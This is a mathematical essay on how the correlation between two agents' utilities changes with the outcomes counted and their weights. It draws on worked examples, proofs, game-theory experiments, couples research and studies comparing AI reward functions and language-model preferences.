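# How the correlation between two agents' goals depends on which outcomes are counted

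## What it means to correlate two goals

Goal correlation measures how far two agents want the same things. An agent is anything that prefers some outcomes to others and acts on that preference, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. To calculate the correlation, we score each outcome by how much each agent prefers it, then correlate the two lists of scores. The result lies between 1, where every gain for one agent comes with a proportional gain for the other, and −1, where it comes with a proportional loss. The result also depends on how much weight each outcome gets, and people often choose the weights without saying so.

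Suppose two agents value six possible outcomes, A to F, at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (10, 6), (8, 8) and (6, 10), with the first agent's value first in each pair. If all six outcomes have equal weight, the correlation is 0.81, so the agents look like allies. If A and B cannot happen, the correlation over the remaining four is 0.54. If both agents are also competent enough to avoid C, and D, E and F are equally likely, the correlation is −1. The same two agents then look like perfect rivals, even though their preferences have not changed.

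### The terms and the arithmetic

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, complete in the sense that the description leaves out nothing either agent cares about. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. A reference distribution is a set of weights over outcomes, none of them negative, adding up to 1. Goal correlation is the Pearson correlation between two agents' utilities under a stated reference distribution. Write u and v for the two utility functions, p for the weights, and ū and v̄ for the weighted averages of u and v. Then

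ρ = Σ p(x)·(u(x) − ū)·(v(x) − v̄) / √[ Σ p(x)·(u(x) − ū)² × Σ p(x)·(v(x) − v̄)² ]

where each sum runs over the outcomes x. With equal weights on all six outcomes, both agents' utilities average 27/6 = 4.5. Subtract that from every entry, multiply the two deviations for each outcome, and add up the products.

| Outcome | u | v | u − 4.5 | v − 4.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 20.25 |
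| B | 1 | 1 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 8.25 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| F | 6 | 10 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 8.25 |

The products sum to 67.5. Each agent's squared deviations sum to 83.5, so the square root of the product of those two sums is 83.5 as well. The weights of 1/6 cancel, and the correlation is 67.5/83.5 = 0.81.

The other two figures are calculated the same way, but they differ so much because the averages change with the set of outcomes. Over C, D, E and F, both agents average 6.5. The products of their deviations from that average sum to 19 and each agent's squared deviations sum to 35, so the correlation is 19/35, or about 0.54. Over D, E and F, both agents average 8. E is exactly at the average and contributes nothing, while D and F contribute −4 each, so the correlation is −8/8, or −1.

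The correlation is undefined if the weights all fall on one outcome, or if an agent is indifferent among all the outcomes that carry weight, because the denominator is then zero. In *The Axiom of Consent*, a working paper on coordination among several agents, Farzulla (2026) defines alignment between objectives so that whoever reports a correlation must declare the probability measure, and both objectives must vary under it.

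### Why a correlation

Utility scales have no natural zero or unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this with a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must be 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the traveller's preferences equally well.

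A measure of agreement should have the same value on either scale. Pearson correlation does, because subtracting the average removes any added constant and dividing by the spread removes the multiplier. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) relies on this property when comparing goals by the "Pearson distance", √((1 − ρ)/2). In the example, replacing the second agent's utilities v with 4v + 1 changes the numerator to 270 and the denominator to 334, but the ratio is still 0.81.

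Cosine similarity uses the raw utilities without subtracting their averages, so it depends on where each agent's scale places zero. It is 0.92 both for the six outcomes above and for D, E and F alone, so it doesn't reveal the rivalry over those three. Subtracting each agent's average utility first fixes this, because cosine similarity then equals Pearson correlation.

Correlation cannot show which agent has more at stake, because the utilities of an agent that cares intensely and one that barely cares may differ only by a multiplier, which does not affect correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the stronger claim that, without extra assumptions, utilities do not support any comparisons between persons, in level or in unit. Correlation also depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes, which a ranking alone does not provide. Raising the second agent's value for F from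 10 to 100 leaves its ranking of the six outcomes unchanged but lowers the equal-weight correlation from 0.81 to 0.25.

Measuring the utilities of real agents usually involves drawing up a list of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs from a curated set of 500 written outcomes, fitted utilities to the choices, and compared the models' utilities by cosine similarity. More capable models had more similar utilities. The list is a reference distribution that gives each of its outcomes a weight of 1/500 and every other outcome a weight of zero. A different list of 500 outcomes might produce different similarities.

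The utilities may also be less reliable than the arithmetic suggests. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, presented 15 outcomes to eight language models in five prompt formats. Among the five models that gave enough usable answers, 87.6 per cent of the variance between models was specific to the combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4 per cent would remain if the format changed. A correlation computed from one format has this problem whatever weights the outcomes are given.

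### Goals that play out step by step

The vocabulary for situations that unfold over time comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in a state. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and it may involve chance. A reward function is the step-by-step version of a utility function. It assigns a number to each state, each state-action pair, or each transition from one state to the next. A state is reachable if some policy can lead to it from the starting point.

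For example, four squares, numbered 1 to 4, lie in a row with a wall between squares 3 and 4. A robot starts on square 1 and at each step can move left, move right or stay. The state is the square it stands on. Square 4 is a conceivable state, and a reward function can assign it a number, but no policy can get the robot there.

Now let the robot walk to square 3 and stay. Its occupancy measure is the share of time it spends on each square, with later steps discounted. If each step counts for 0.9 times the one before, the shares of successive steps are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. Square 1 therefore gets 0.10, square 2 gets 0.09, and square 3 gets all the rest, 0.81. A robot that never moves puts everything on square 1, although squares 2 and 3 are as reachable as before. (Under that policy no correlation exists, for want of anything that varies.)

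*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the fact that a policy's total discounted reward, scaled so that the discount weights sum to 1, equals the average reward under the policy's occupancy measure. For example, if a goal gives a reward of 1 on square 3 and 0 elsewhere, the walking robot scores 0.81 on it. The weights used to compute a correlation "under a policy" are therefore the same weights that determine how well the policy serves each goal.

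### Three choices of weights

Giving every conceivable outcome equal weight tests whether the two agents would want the same things in any circumstances. With this weighting, the correlation in the example was 0.81. Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions over a reference distribution of transitions, which they call a coverage distribution. They allow it to be uniform and to include transitions that are impossible in the present environment.

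Someone who cares about one particular environment may prefer to compare the agents' goals only over the outcomes they can reach there, which gave the earlier correlation of 0.54. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach, using a model of the environment to keep the comparison close to transitions that could physically occur. Knowing which outcomes are reachable doesn't determine how much weight each should get. The figure of 0.54 assumes that the four reachable outcomes count equally.

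The narrowest kind of correlation measures whether the agents agree about what happens when somebody follows a given policy. Laidlaw and colleagues correlate two reward functions over the state-action pairs visited by a base policy, meaning the ordinary behaviour before anyone optimizes further. The −1 in the example is also this kind of correlation, but it comes from competent behaviour rather than a base policy. If clumsy agents stumbled into all six outcomes equally often, the correlation would be 0.81 again. The weighting for "the outcomes that actually happen" therefore depends on the policy.

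### Correlation across outcomes and across draws of goals

Game theorists use nearly the same name for a different quantity. Those who study large games seldom care about one particular table of payoffs, so they draw tables at random and ask what typically happens. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) draw all the payoffs once and hold them fixed while the players learn. A parameter Γ controls how the players' payoffs relate at any given outcome. With two players, Γ = −1 makes the payoffs sum to zero, Γ = 0 makes them unrelated, and Γ = 1 makes them identical. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022) uses a similar but simpler method, in which the second player's payoff at each outcome equals the first player's with probability p and is otherwise drawn independently.

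These are correlations across draws of goals. Each one is calculated for a single outcome, say D, by drawing thousands of pairs of goals and correlating the two goals' values for D across the pairs. The 0.81 is a correlation across outcomes for one fixed pair of goals. Gridworld experiments with two agents have also used correlations across draws, so a reported "correlation between the agents' rewards" could be either kind.

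I suspect the confusion persists because the two often coincide.

 

In the games of Sanders and colleagues, the payoffs at different outcomes are independent, so a single two-player table with very many outcomes is a large sample, and its equal-weight correlation is close to Γ. With few outcomes, the correlation can be far from Γ. For example, if pairs of unrelated goals over three outcomes are drawn from normal distributions with Γ = 0, a third of the pairs will have a correlation above 0.87 or below −0.87.

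The correlation across outcomes and the correlation across draws can even have opposite signs. Suppose each draw adds the same common level to both agents' utilities at every outcome, then at each outcome adds a contested amount to one agent's utility and subtracts it from the other's. Every pair of agents drawn this way has a correlation of −1 across outcomes. But if the common level has a variance of 9 and the contested amount a variance of 1, the correlation across draws at any single outcome is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The common level only sets the arbitrary zero of the utility scale, yet it makes agents with directly opposed goals appear to agree.

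Farzulla warns that under a treatment labelled "opposition" in a multi-agent learning study, the objectives may not be negatively correlated over the feasible states.

### What counts as conflict

Conflict here means that one agent's optimization leaves the other worse off than a stated baseline. If it meant a negative correlation instead, each weighting would perfectly predict its own version of conflict, so asking which weighting predicts conflict would be circular. Farzulla likewise asks that studies specify the outcome they set out to predict separately from the index meant to predict it.

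The definition is modeled on Laidlaw and colleagues' account of reward hacking, in which a system optimizes a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the one its designers want. They define reward hacking as occurring when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy. The same test applies to two agents if the second agent's reward replaces the true reward. It compares the second agent's reward under the optimized policy with that agent's reward under the base policy, so it does not require comparing utilities between agents.

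Whether there is conflict depends on the baseline. If the first agent chooses freely among the six outcomes, it picks D, which the second agent values at 6. This is conflict if the baseline was E, because the second agent drops from 8 to 6, but not if the baseline was C, because it rises from 2 to 6. The correlation over D, E and F is −1 in both cases. Regret, the amount one goal loses when behaviour serves another goal instead, does not depend on the baseline. The second agent would have got 10 from its favourite outcome, F, so its regret is 4 in both cases.

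## How far a change of weights can move the correlation

In the six-outcome example, a change of weights took the correlation from 0.81 to −1. More generally, for nearly any two agents, some choice of weights produces nearly any correlation. The easiest way to see why is to compare the outcomes with each other, two at a time, instead of with the average.

### Comparing outcomes in pairs

The numerator of the correlation is the covariance. It decides the sign, because the denominator is always positive. The covariance has a second form:

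Cov(u, v) = ½ Σ p(x)·p(y)·[u(x) − u(y)]·[v(x) − v(y)]

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of outcomes x and y. The half is there because each pair appears twice, once in each order. To check the formula, multiply out the two brackets. The terms u(x)v(x) and u(y)v(y) each sum to the average of u times v, and the two cross terms each sum to −ū·v̄. Half the total is the average product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance.

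The pair x and y adds to the covariance if both agents prefer the same outcome, because the brackets then have the same sign. It subtracts if they prefer different outcomes, and contributes nothing if either agent is indifferent. A pair has a larger effect when the agents see large gaps between its outcomes and when both outcomes carry a lot of weight.

The six outcomes form 15 pairs. The agents agree on twelve of them, and the products for those twelve sum to 429. They disagree on D–E and E–F, whose products are −4 each, and on D–F, whose product is −16, for a total of −24. With equal weights, each product is multiplied by 1/36, so the covariance is (429 − 24)/36 = 11.25. All twelve agreeing pairs include A, B or C, so setting the weights of those three outcomes to zero leaves only the pairs on which the agents disagree.

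### Which correlations the weights can produce

Suppose the list of outcomes is finite and every outcome must get a positive weight. If the agents strictly agree about at least one pair of outcomes and strictly disagree about at least one other, then for any number r strictly between −1 and 1, some set of weights gives a correlation of r.

The proof finds one set of positive weights with a correlation above r and another with a correlation below r, then moves gradually from one to the other. If all the weight is on the two outcomes of an agreeing pair, the correlation is 1, because two points always lie on a straight line and this line rises. The correlation changes continuously with the weights, so it stays above r when a small enough amount of weight is moved to each of the other outcomes. Starting from a disagreeing pair, where the correlation is −1, gives positive weights with a correlation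 below r in the same way. Each outcome's weight then changes linearly from its value in the first set to its value in the second. Every weight stays positive along the way, and neither agent is indifferent among all the outcomes, so the correlation's denominator never reaches zero and the correlation never jumps. It starts above r and ends below it, so at some point it equals r.

In the example, giving 49 per cent each to A and E and 0.5 per cent to each of the other four outcomes produces a correlation of 0.995. Giving 49 per cent each to D and F instead produces a correlation of only −0.68, because A, B and C still form agreeing pairs with very large gaps, despite their small weights. Cutting the four small weights to 0.1 per cent each lowers the correlation to −0.93. The correlation cannot be exactly 1 or −1 while every outcome has some weight, because the six points do not all lie on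 one line.

The conditions on the agents are easy to meet. If two agents rank six outcomes independently and without ties, they have a 1 in 720 chance of agreeing on the order of every pair, and the same chance of disagreeing on every pair. In the other 718 of the 720 cases, changing the weights can produce any correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

This doesn't mean that every weighting is equally reasonable, or that a small adjustment will always do. If no outcome's weight more than doubles or halves, an agreeing pair keeps at least a quarter of its vote and a disagreeing pair at most quadruples. In the example, 429/4 still exceeds 24 × 4, so the correlation stays positive. (Guarantees that carry from one distribution to another need some limit like this on how far the weights move.)

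### Agents who never disagree

Two utility functions are comonotone if the agents never rank two outcomes in opposite orders, though one agent may be indifferent where the other has a preference. Every term in the pair formula is then zero or positive, so the covariance cannot be negative under any weights.

This is Chebyshev's inequality for sums and integrals, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Chebyshev inequality* dates to 1882 and proves from the same product of differences. Conversely, if the agents rank even one pair of outcomes oppositely, putting nearly all the weight on that pair makes the covariance negative. *Chebyshev inequalities and comonotonicity* (Armstrong, 1994) proves both directions for general probability distributions, so the list of outcomes need not be finite. *General form of Chebyshev type inequality for generalized Sugeno integral* (Boczek, Hovana and Hutník,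 2019) describes this as the best result available for ordinary weights, where the weight of a group of outcomes is the sum of the weights of its non-overlapping parts. It notes that the inequality can fail for measures without this property.

Comonotone agents, too, can have a covariance of zero only if one of them is indifferent among all the weighted outcomes. Otherwise, their correlation is positive. Jakubowski (2020) proved in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality* that when two quantities never fall as a third rises, their covariance is zero only if one of them is constant. Comonotone utilities meet this condition, with the sum of the two utilities as the third quantity.

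Two agents can rank outcomes in the same order and still have a low correlation. Take three outcomes that the agents value at (0, 0), (1, 10) and (11, 11). With equal weights the correlation is 0.64. With 98 per cent of the weight on the middle outcome and 1 per cent on each of the others, it is 0.21. For the first agent, most of the difference in value is between the middle and top outcomes, while for the second it is between the bottom and middle ones. Changing the weights can make the correlation high or low, but it can't make it negative.

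Only perfect agreement is unaffected by the weights. If two utility functions differ only in their zero and their unit, their correlation is 1 under every weighting for which it is defined. Conversely, if the correlation is exactly 1 under a single weighting that gives every outcome some weight, the functions differ only in their zero and their unit.

### Agreement between groups, disagreement within them

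The pair formula counts agreements one at a time. Sorting the outcomes into groups helps show where the agreement comes from, because the covariance then splits into two parts. The first is the covariance between the two agents' group averages, with each group weighted by its share of the total weight. The second is the average of the covariances inside the groups, weighted the same way. The two parts always add up to the full covariance, a rule called the law of total covariance.

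Put the three poor outcomes, A, B and C, in one group and the three good ones, D, E and F, in the other:

| Part of the covariance | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | averages of (1, 1) and (8, 8), each 3.5 from the overall average: 3.5 × 3.5 | 12.25 |
| Within groups | ½ × (2/3) for the poor outcomes + ½ × (−8/3) for the good ones | −1 |
| Total | | 11.25 |

The large positive part of the covariance comes from one shared opinion, that D, E and F are better than A, B and C. It outweighs the within-group part, which reflects the agents' rivalry over D, E and F. The 0.81 is therefore not a sign that the agents will get along over those three outcomes, since that depends on the within-group part.

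Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, writes the same split in terms of correlations, for data that geographers average over zones such as counties. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between the group averages and the pooled correlation within groups, and the weights depend on how much of the variation lies between groups. In the example, 88 per cent of each agent's variance lies between the two groups, the between-group correlation is 1 and the pooled within-group correlation is −0.6, so the total is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−0.6) = 0.81. The size of the between-group correlation is uninformative here because, as Huang notes, the correlation between two group averages can only be 1 or −1, since two points always lie on a line.

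This is close to Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China. The two countries' overall rates weighted the age groups differently.

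Whether the six-outcome example counts as the paradox depends on the definition. Huang requires only that the pooled within-group correlation and the overall correlation have opposite signs, as they do here (−0.6 and 0.81). The standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to each subgroup separately, and the example doesn't meet it because the agents agree perfectly about A, B and C. Without A and B, the example does meet it, because C on its own has no covariance, the covariance over D, E and F is negative, and the covariance over all four outcomes is positive.

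The encyclopedia also reports simulations in which such reversals occurred in at most about 3 per cent of randomly generated tables. I don't find that very reassuring, because people who compare two agents' goals don't usually choose at random which outcomes to leave out. They tend to leave out the outcomes that nobody would choose, which are the ones both agents dislike.

### How grouping changes the answer

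The correlation also depends on how outcomes are grouped. In practice, an entry in a list of outcomes rarely describes a single complete outcome. For example, "the two countries sign a trade agreement" covers many possible agreements, and whoever assigns it a utility has to average over them in some way.

Huang proves that averaging within zones can change a correlation as much as reweighting can. If two continuously distributed quantities are not exactly linearly related, some division into three zones will produce any chosen correlation between their zone averages, from −1 to 1 inclusive. On a simulated map of 400 small areas where the underlying correlation was 0.35, different ways of grouping the areas into 20 connected zones produced correlations from −0.95 to 1.00.

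If the six outcomes are grouped in pairs, A with D, B with E, and C with F, the group averages are (5, 3), (4.5, 4.5) and (4, 6). These points lie on a downward-sloping line, so the correlation across the groups is −1. Every outcome is still included, and each still has a weight of 1/6.

Nobody would naturally put A, the worst outcome for both agents, in the same category as D. About 99 per cent of the first agent's variance is inside those three groups, and averaging removes it. Sensible groups distort the correlation much less. Huang uses the share of variance inside the groups to derive a limit on the error. If that share is 10 per cent for both agents and the true correlation is 0.5, grouping can move the correlation by at most 0.17. Grouping outcomes is therefore fairly safe when each agent values them about equally, but it may not be when they merely have similar descriptions.

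### Seeing only part of the scale

People who study admissions and hiring have long dealt with a version of this problem, which they call range restriction. A university that wants to know whether its entrance test predicts how well students do can observe only the students it admitted. Their test scores cover only part of the range, so the correlation between scores and performance is usually lower than it would be across all applicants.

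Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 university applicants to show how selection changes correlations. Each applicant had a test score and a school grade, and the university admitted the 20 per cent with the highest total of the two. The correlation between test score and grade was 0.01 among all applicants but −0.71 among those admitted, because an applicant with a poor result on one could get in only with an excellent result on the other. The test's correlation with later success also fell, from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted.

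The same thing happens when the two scores are two agents' utilities. Two agents whose preferences are unrelated over all outcomes seem to have opposed preferences over the outcomes with the highest combined value. If one of those outcomes is mediocre for the first agent, it has to be very good for the second, because otherwise its combined value would have been too low.

Admissions researchers have formulas that estimate the full correlation from the restricted one, but these can fail when applied to goals. The simplest, as Zimmermann and colleagues explain, assumes that the straight-line relation among the admitted continues among the rejected, with the same amount of scatter around it. That is often plausible for test scores, but it is false in the six-outcome example. D, E and F lie exactly on the line v = 16 − u. At u = 2, that line predicts that the second agent values C at 14, but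 the actual value is 2. Using the formula here would wrongly extend the agents' opposition over good outcomes to all outcomes, when they in fact agree about what is bad.

### A small weight on a bad outcome

A small weight on C is enough to change the sign of the correlation. The correlation is −1 when only D, E and F are counted. Both agents value C at 2, which is 6 below their average for D, E and F. If C has weight p and the other three share the rest equally, the between-group part of the covariance is 36p(1 − p) and the within-group part is −(8/3)(1 − p). These cancel when 36p = 8/3, so the correlation changes sign at p = 2/27, or about 7.4 per cent. The correlation simplifies to (27p − 2)/(27p + 2).

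| Weight on C | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1% | −0.76 |
| 5% | −0.19 |
| 7.4% (2/27) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.74 |

As the probability of C rises past 2/27 (about 7.4 per cent), the correlation changes from negative to positive, and the agents go from looking like rivals to looking like allies. Two analysts with identical information about what both agents want would therefore disagree about the sign if one gave C a 5 per cent chance and the other gave it 10 per cent.

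The threshold also falls quickly as the shared bad outcome gets worse. If both agents value it d below the average of the good outcomes, the correlation changes sign at a weight of 8/(3d²). For A, which is 8 below, that is about 4.2 per cent. For a catastrophe 100 below, it is 1 in 3,750, and a weight of 1 per cent produces a correlation of 0.95. Nearly everyone would rather avoid a catastrophe, so including one can make almost any two agents look like close allies, even though they might still fight over everything else.

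*The s-value* (2021) proposes measuring the fragility of a result by the smallest shift in a distribution that changes the result's sign. The size of a shift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the further apart two distributions are. The s-value is e raised to minus the smallest such divergence, so a value near 1 means that a very small shift is enough to change the sign. The divergence between equal weights on C, D, E and F and the 2/27 weighting is about 0.105. The s-value of the 0.54 correlation is therefore at least 0.90, which makes its sign fragile.

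Results from real data can be at least as sensitive to a change of weights. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) looks for small sets of observations whose removal would overturn a study's conclusion. Removing an observation is equivalent to setting its weight to zero. Removing less than 1 per cent of the sample reversed some results from prominent economics papers. In a study of Oregon's Medicaid programme, a form of public health insurance, it changed the sign of the estimated effect on certain health outcomes.

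*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) concludes from results like these that a useful test of stability has to restrict which shifts count, because a very small shift can usually change a sign if any shift is allowed. For goal correlation, the choice of weights therefore needs a reason, such as what the environment permits or how the agents behave.

### Rank correlations have the same problem

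Part of the problem in the last example was the size of the gaps between outcomes. A single terrible outcome can dominate the covariance because its distance from the others enters the formula twice, once for each agent. One remedy is to ignore the gaps and use only each agent's ranking of the outcomes.

Kendall's rank correlation does this with the same pairs. Each agreeing pair counts +1 and each disagreeing pair −1, whatever the size of the gaps. When outcomes have unequal weights, a natural extension multiplies each pair's count by the weights of its two outcomes, then divides by the total weight of all the pairs on which neither agent is indifferent. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each utility with its rank and computes an ordinary Pearson correlation. Here are all three for the example, with equal weights:

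| Outcomes counted | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| C, D, E, F | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D, E, F | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The rank correlations can fall just as far, by almost the same proof as before. Both measures are close to 1 when nearly all the weight is on an agreeing pair, and close to −1 when it is on a disagreeing pair. They change continuously as the weight shifts from one pair to the other, so they take every value in between. This holds whether Spearman's ranks stay fixed or adjust to the weights.

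If two agents rank all the outcomes identically and without ties, Kendall's and Spearman's measures are both 1 under every weighting. The agents with utilities (0, 0), (1, 10) and (11, 11), whose Pearson correlation fell to 0.21, therefore count as fully agreeing. Using ranks also limits the influence of a catastrophe, because the worst outcome is ranked last whether it is slightly worse than the rest or a thousand times worse. With weight p on C and the rest shared equally among D, E and F, Kendall's measure changes sign at p = 1/4, whereas the Pearson correlation does so at p = 2/27. When C has a weight of 10 per cent, the Pearson correlation is 0.15 and Kendall's measure is −0.5, so the sign depends on the choice of measure as well as the choice of weights.

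The drawback of ranks is that they count a trivial disagreement as much as a serious one. If D, E and F differed by pennies and C were ruinous for both agents, Kendall's measure would still be −0.5 at that 10 per cent weight. The agents would have a strong common interest in avoiding C, but the measure would not reflect how strong it is, because it ignores the size of the gaps between outcomes.

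## Giving every conceivable outcome equal weight

People comparing two agents' goals often start with a list of outcomes and weight them all equally because they have no reason to favour any of them. Game theorists do this with the cells of a payoff table, social psychologists with the ways a couple might divide a chore, and AI researchers with written descriptions of events. The calculation needs only the list and the two agents' utilities, so it is easy to use, but it can be badly wrong because it doesn't account for what the environment allows or how the agents behave.

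### Correlating the cells of a payoff table

A payoff table shows what each of two players gets from every combination of their choices. If each player has two options, the table has four cells. *Game Harmony* (Zizzo, 2000) proposed correlating the players' payoffs across all the cells. Two drivers who only need to pick the same side of the road have a correlation of 1.

Counting each cell once amounts to assuming that both players choose at random, with every option equally likely. Real players avoid options that are bad for them, so some cells almost never occur, yet these can affect the correlation as much as the cell where the game usually ends.

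An alternative is to count only equilibrium cells, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Zizzo rejected this because it would hide the conflict in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1. Their payoffs in that cell are equal, with no sign of disagreement. Across all four cells the correlation is −0.69, which reflects the temptation to exploit the other player.

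The measure has predicted cooperation fairly well in experiments. Zizzo (2004), in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, reports correlations of 0.557 to 0.962 between game harmony and how often people cooperated, depending on the games and the definition of cooperation. *Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* found that simple versions of the measure explained at least two-thirds of the variance in average cooperation. Zizzo and Tan (2011), in *Game harmony*, also found support for it in well-known and randomly generated games.

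Cells that nobody expects to reach help predict behaviour, which is a little surprising. Zizzo suggests that people treat a game as a coordination problem if it resembles one, so the whole table affects their choices. A player who calculates the best option has no reason to be influenced this way. The results were also weaker for random games than for familiar ones. A correlation of 0.557 leaves about 69 per cent of the variance in cooperation unexplained.

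### Couples, chores and managers

The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut had introduced a similar measure, the index of correspondence, in 1978. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, illustrates it with an imaginary couple whose apartment needs cleaning. Each partner rates the four possibilities, with negative numbers for dissatisfaction:

| Who cleans | His rating | Her rating |
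|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 5 |
| Only he does | −6 | 3 |
| Only she does | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | −1 | −5 |

The index separates three influences on each person's ratings. R is the effect of the person's own choice, F is the effect of the partner's choice, and B is the effect of both doing the same thing. His ratings average −1.5 when he cleans and 3.5 when he doesn't, so his R is −5. By the same method, his F is 9 and his B is 0, while hers are 4.5 for R, 5.5 for F and −2.5 for B. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two people, the index is

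2(R₁F₂ + F₁R₂ + B₁B₂) / (R₁² + F₁² + B₁² + R₂² + F₂² + B₂²)

For this couple, the correlation is 26/162.75, or 0.16. The first product in the numerator is negative because she wants him to clean and he dislikes it. The second is positive and larger in magnitude because he wants her to clean and she likes it.

In a table where each agent has two options, this index equals twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances, with every cell weighted equally. It therefore has the same sign as the Pearson correlation, which is 0.17 here. Unlike the Pearson correlation, the index depends on the units of the ratings. If she multiplied all her ratings by ten, it would fall from 0.16 to 0.04.

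In *Interdependence*, Victor and Blackburn (1987) apply the index to a sales manager and a credit manager who must each approve or reject a customer's order. The index is 0.8 for a reliable customer, whom both want to approve, and −0.8 for a doubtful one, whom only the sales manager wants to approve. Equal weighting does no harm here, because the effect of one manager's decision on the other is always the same. The index would keep its sign however often each manager approved orders, as long as they decided independently.

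The choice of activities mattered a good deal for real couples. Borden surveyed 17 married and 15 unmarried couples and calculated one index for four leisure activities and another for four household chores. The leisure index correlated at 0.38 with the partners' satisfaction with their relationship, while the chores index correlated at only 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

Even for a single activity, the answers depended on which events the questionnaire listed. One set of questions about the cinema asked people to imagine each partner going to their own or the other's preferred film, while another asked about going or not going. The two sets gave nearly unrelated estimates of R, F and B, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.11.

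### A negative correlation without a conflict

Equal weighting can make a game look hostile when the players have nothing to fight about. In this one, the first player chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and the first player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 2, −4 |
| Bottom | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The first player does better with top whether the second chooses left (3 instead of −4) or right (2 instead of 0). The payoffs are symmetric, so the second player likewise does better with left. They therefore end up at (3, 3), the best cell for both. Yet across the four cells, each player's payoffs average 0.25 and have a variance of 7.1875, while the covariance is −1.8125, so the correlation is −0.25.

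The correlation is negative because equal weighting counts harm that happens only after a mistake. When the second player switches from right to left, the first player gains 1 after choosing top but loses 4 after choosing bottom. Equal weighting averages these into a loss of 1.5, although a sensible first player never chooses bottom. If each player independently chose the better option about 71 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the correlation would be zero, and at 90 per cent it would be 0.20.

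The correlation also ignores how the cells are arranged. Suppose the two unequal cells swap places, so that (−4, 2) is at the top right and (2, −4) at the bottom left. The correlation is still −0.25, but the first player now does better by choosing top only if the second player chooses left more than 80 per cent of the time. The second player faces the same problem. If they don't trust each other enough, they will end up at (0, 0) even though both would prefer (3, 3). Measures based on the players' best responses can distinguish this game from the original.

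In the six-outcome example, the correlation of 0.81 is too high and hides the rivalry over D, E and F, because the unchosen outcomes contain most of the agreement. The correlation is too low in the earlier example, where the unchosen outcomes contain most of the disagreement, so no standard correction would fix both cases.

All this assumes the numbers in the table are the players' real utilities. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) revisits an experiment from around 1960 in which two people got 4 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 1. As in the (3, 3) game, each player got more by cooperating, whatever the other did. The payoffs have a correlation of 0.6, yet at least one player defected in 72 per cent of plays.

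The experimenters thought the players were trying to get ahead of each other, though some may have misunderstood the game. If each person's utility is their own payoff minus half the other's, defecting becomes the better choice whatever the other does, and the correlation falls to −0.38. Concern for the other person has the opposite effect. In Borden's example, the imaginary couple's index rises from 0.16 to 0.61 when they take each other's feelings about cleaning into account. Using the wrong utilities can therefore matter as much as using the wrong weights.

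### Comparing language models

The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, the comparison of language models described earlier, include receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times and presented each pair of outcomes in both orders. Reversing the order mattered because some models kept choosing the same letter, "A" or "B", when they had no clear preference.

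The researchers then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and a spread, chosen to match how often the language model preferred one outcome to another. An algorithm selected the pairs to ask about, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons. Selecting pairs this way made the estimates more accurate but still gave every outcome equal weight.

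The paper suggests that more capable models have more similar utilities because their training data overlap. But less noise could also explain part of the similarity. The less capable models had less confident preferences, and their preferences were more often circular, choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Random errors in two models' utilities lower the correlation between those utilities even if the models' underlying values are the same. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current systems.

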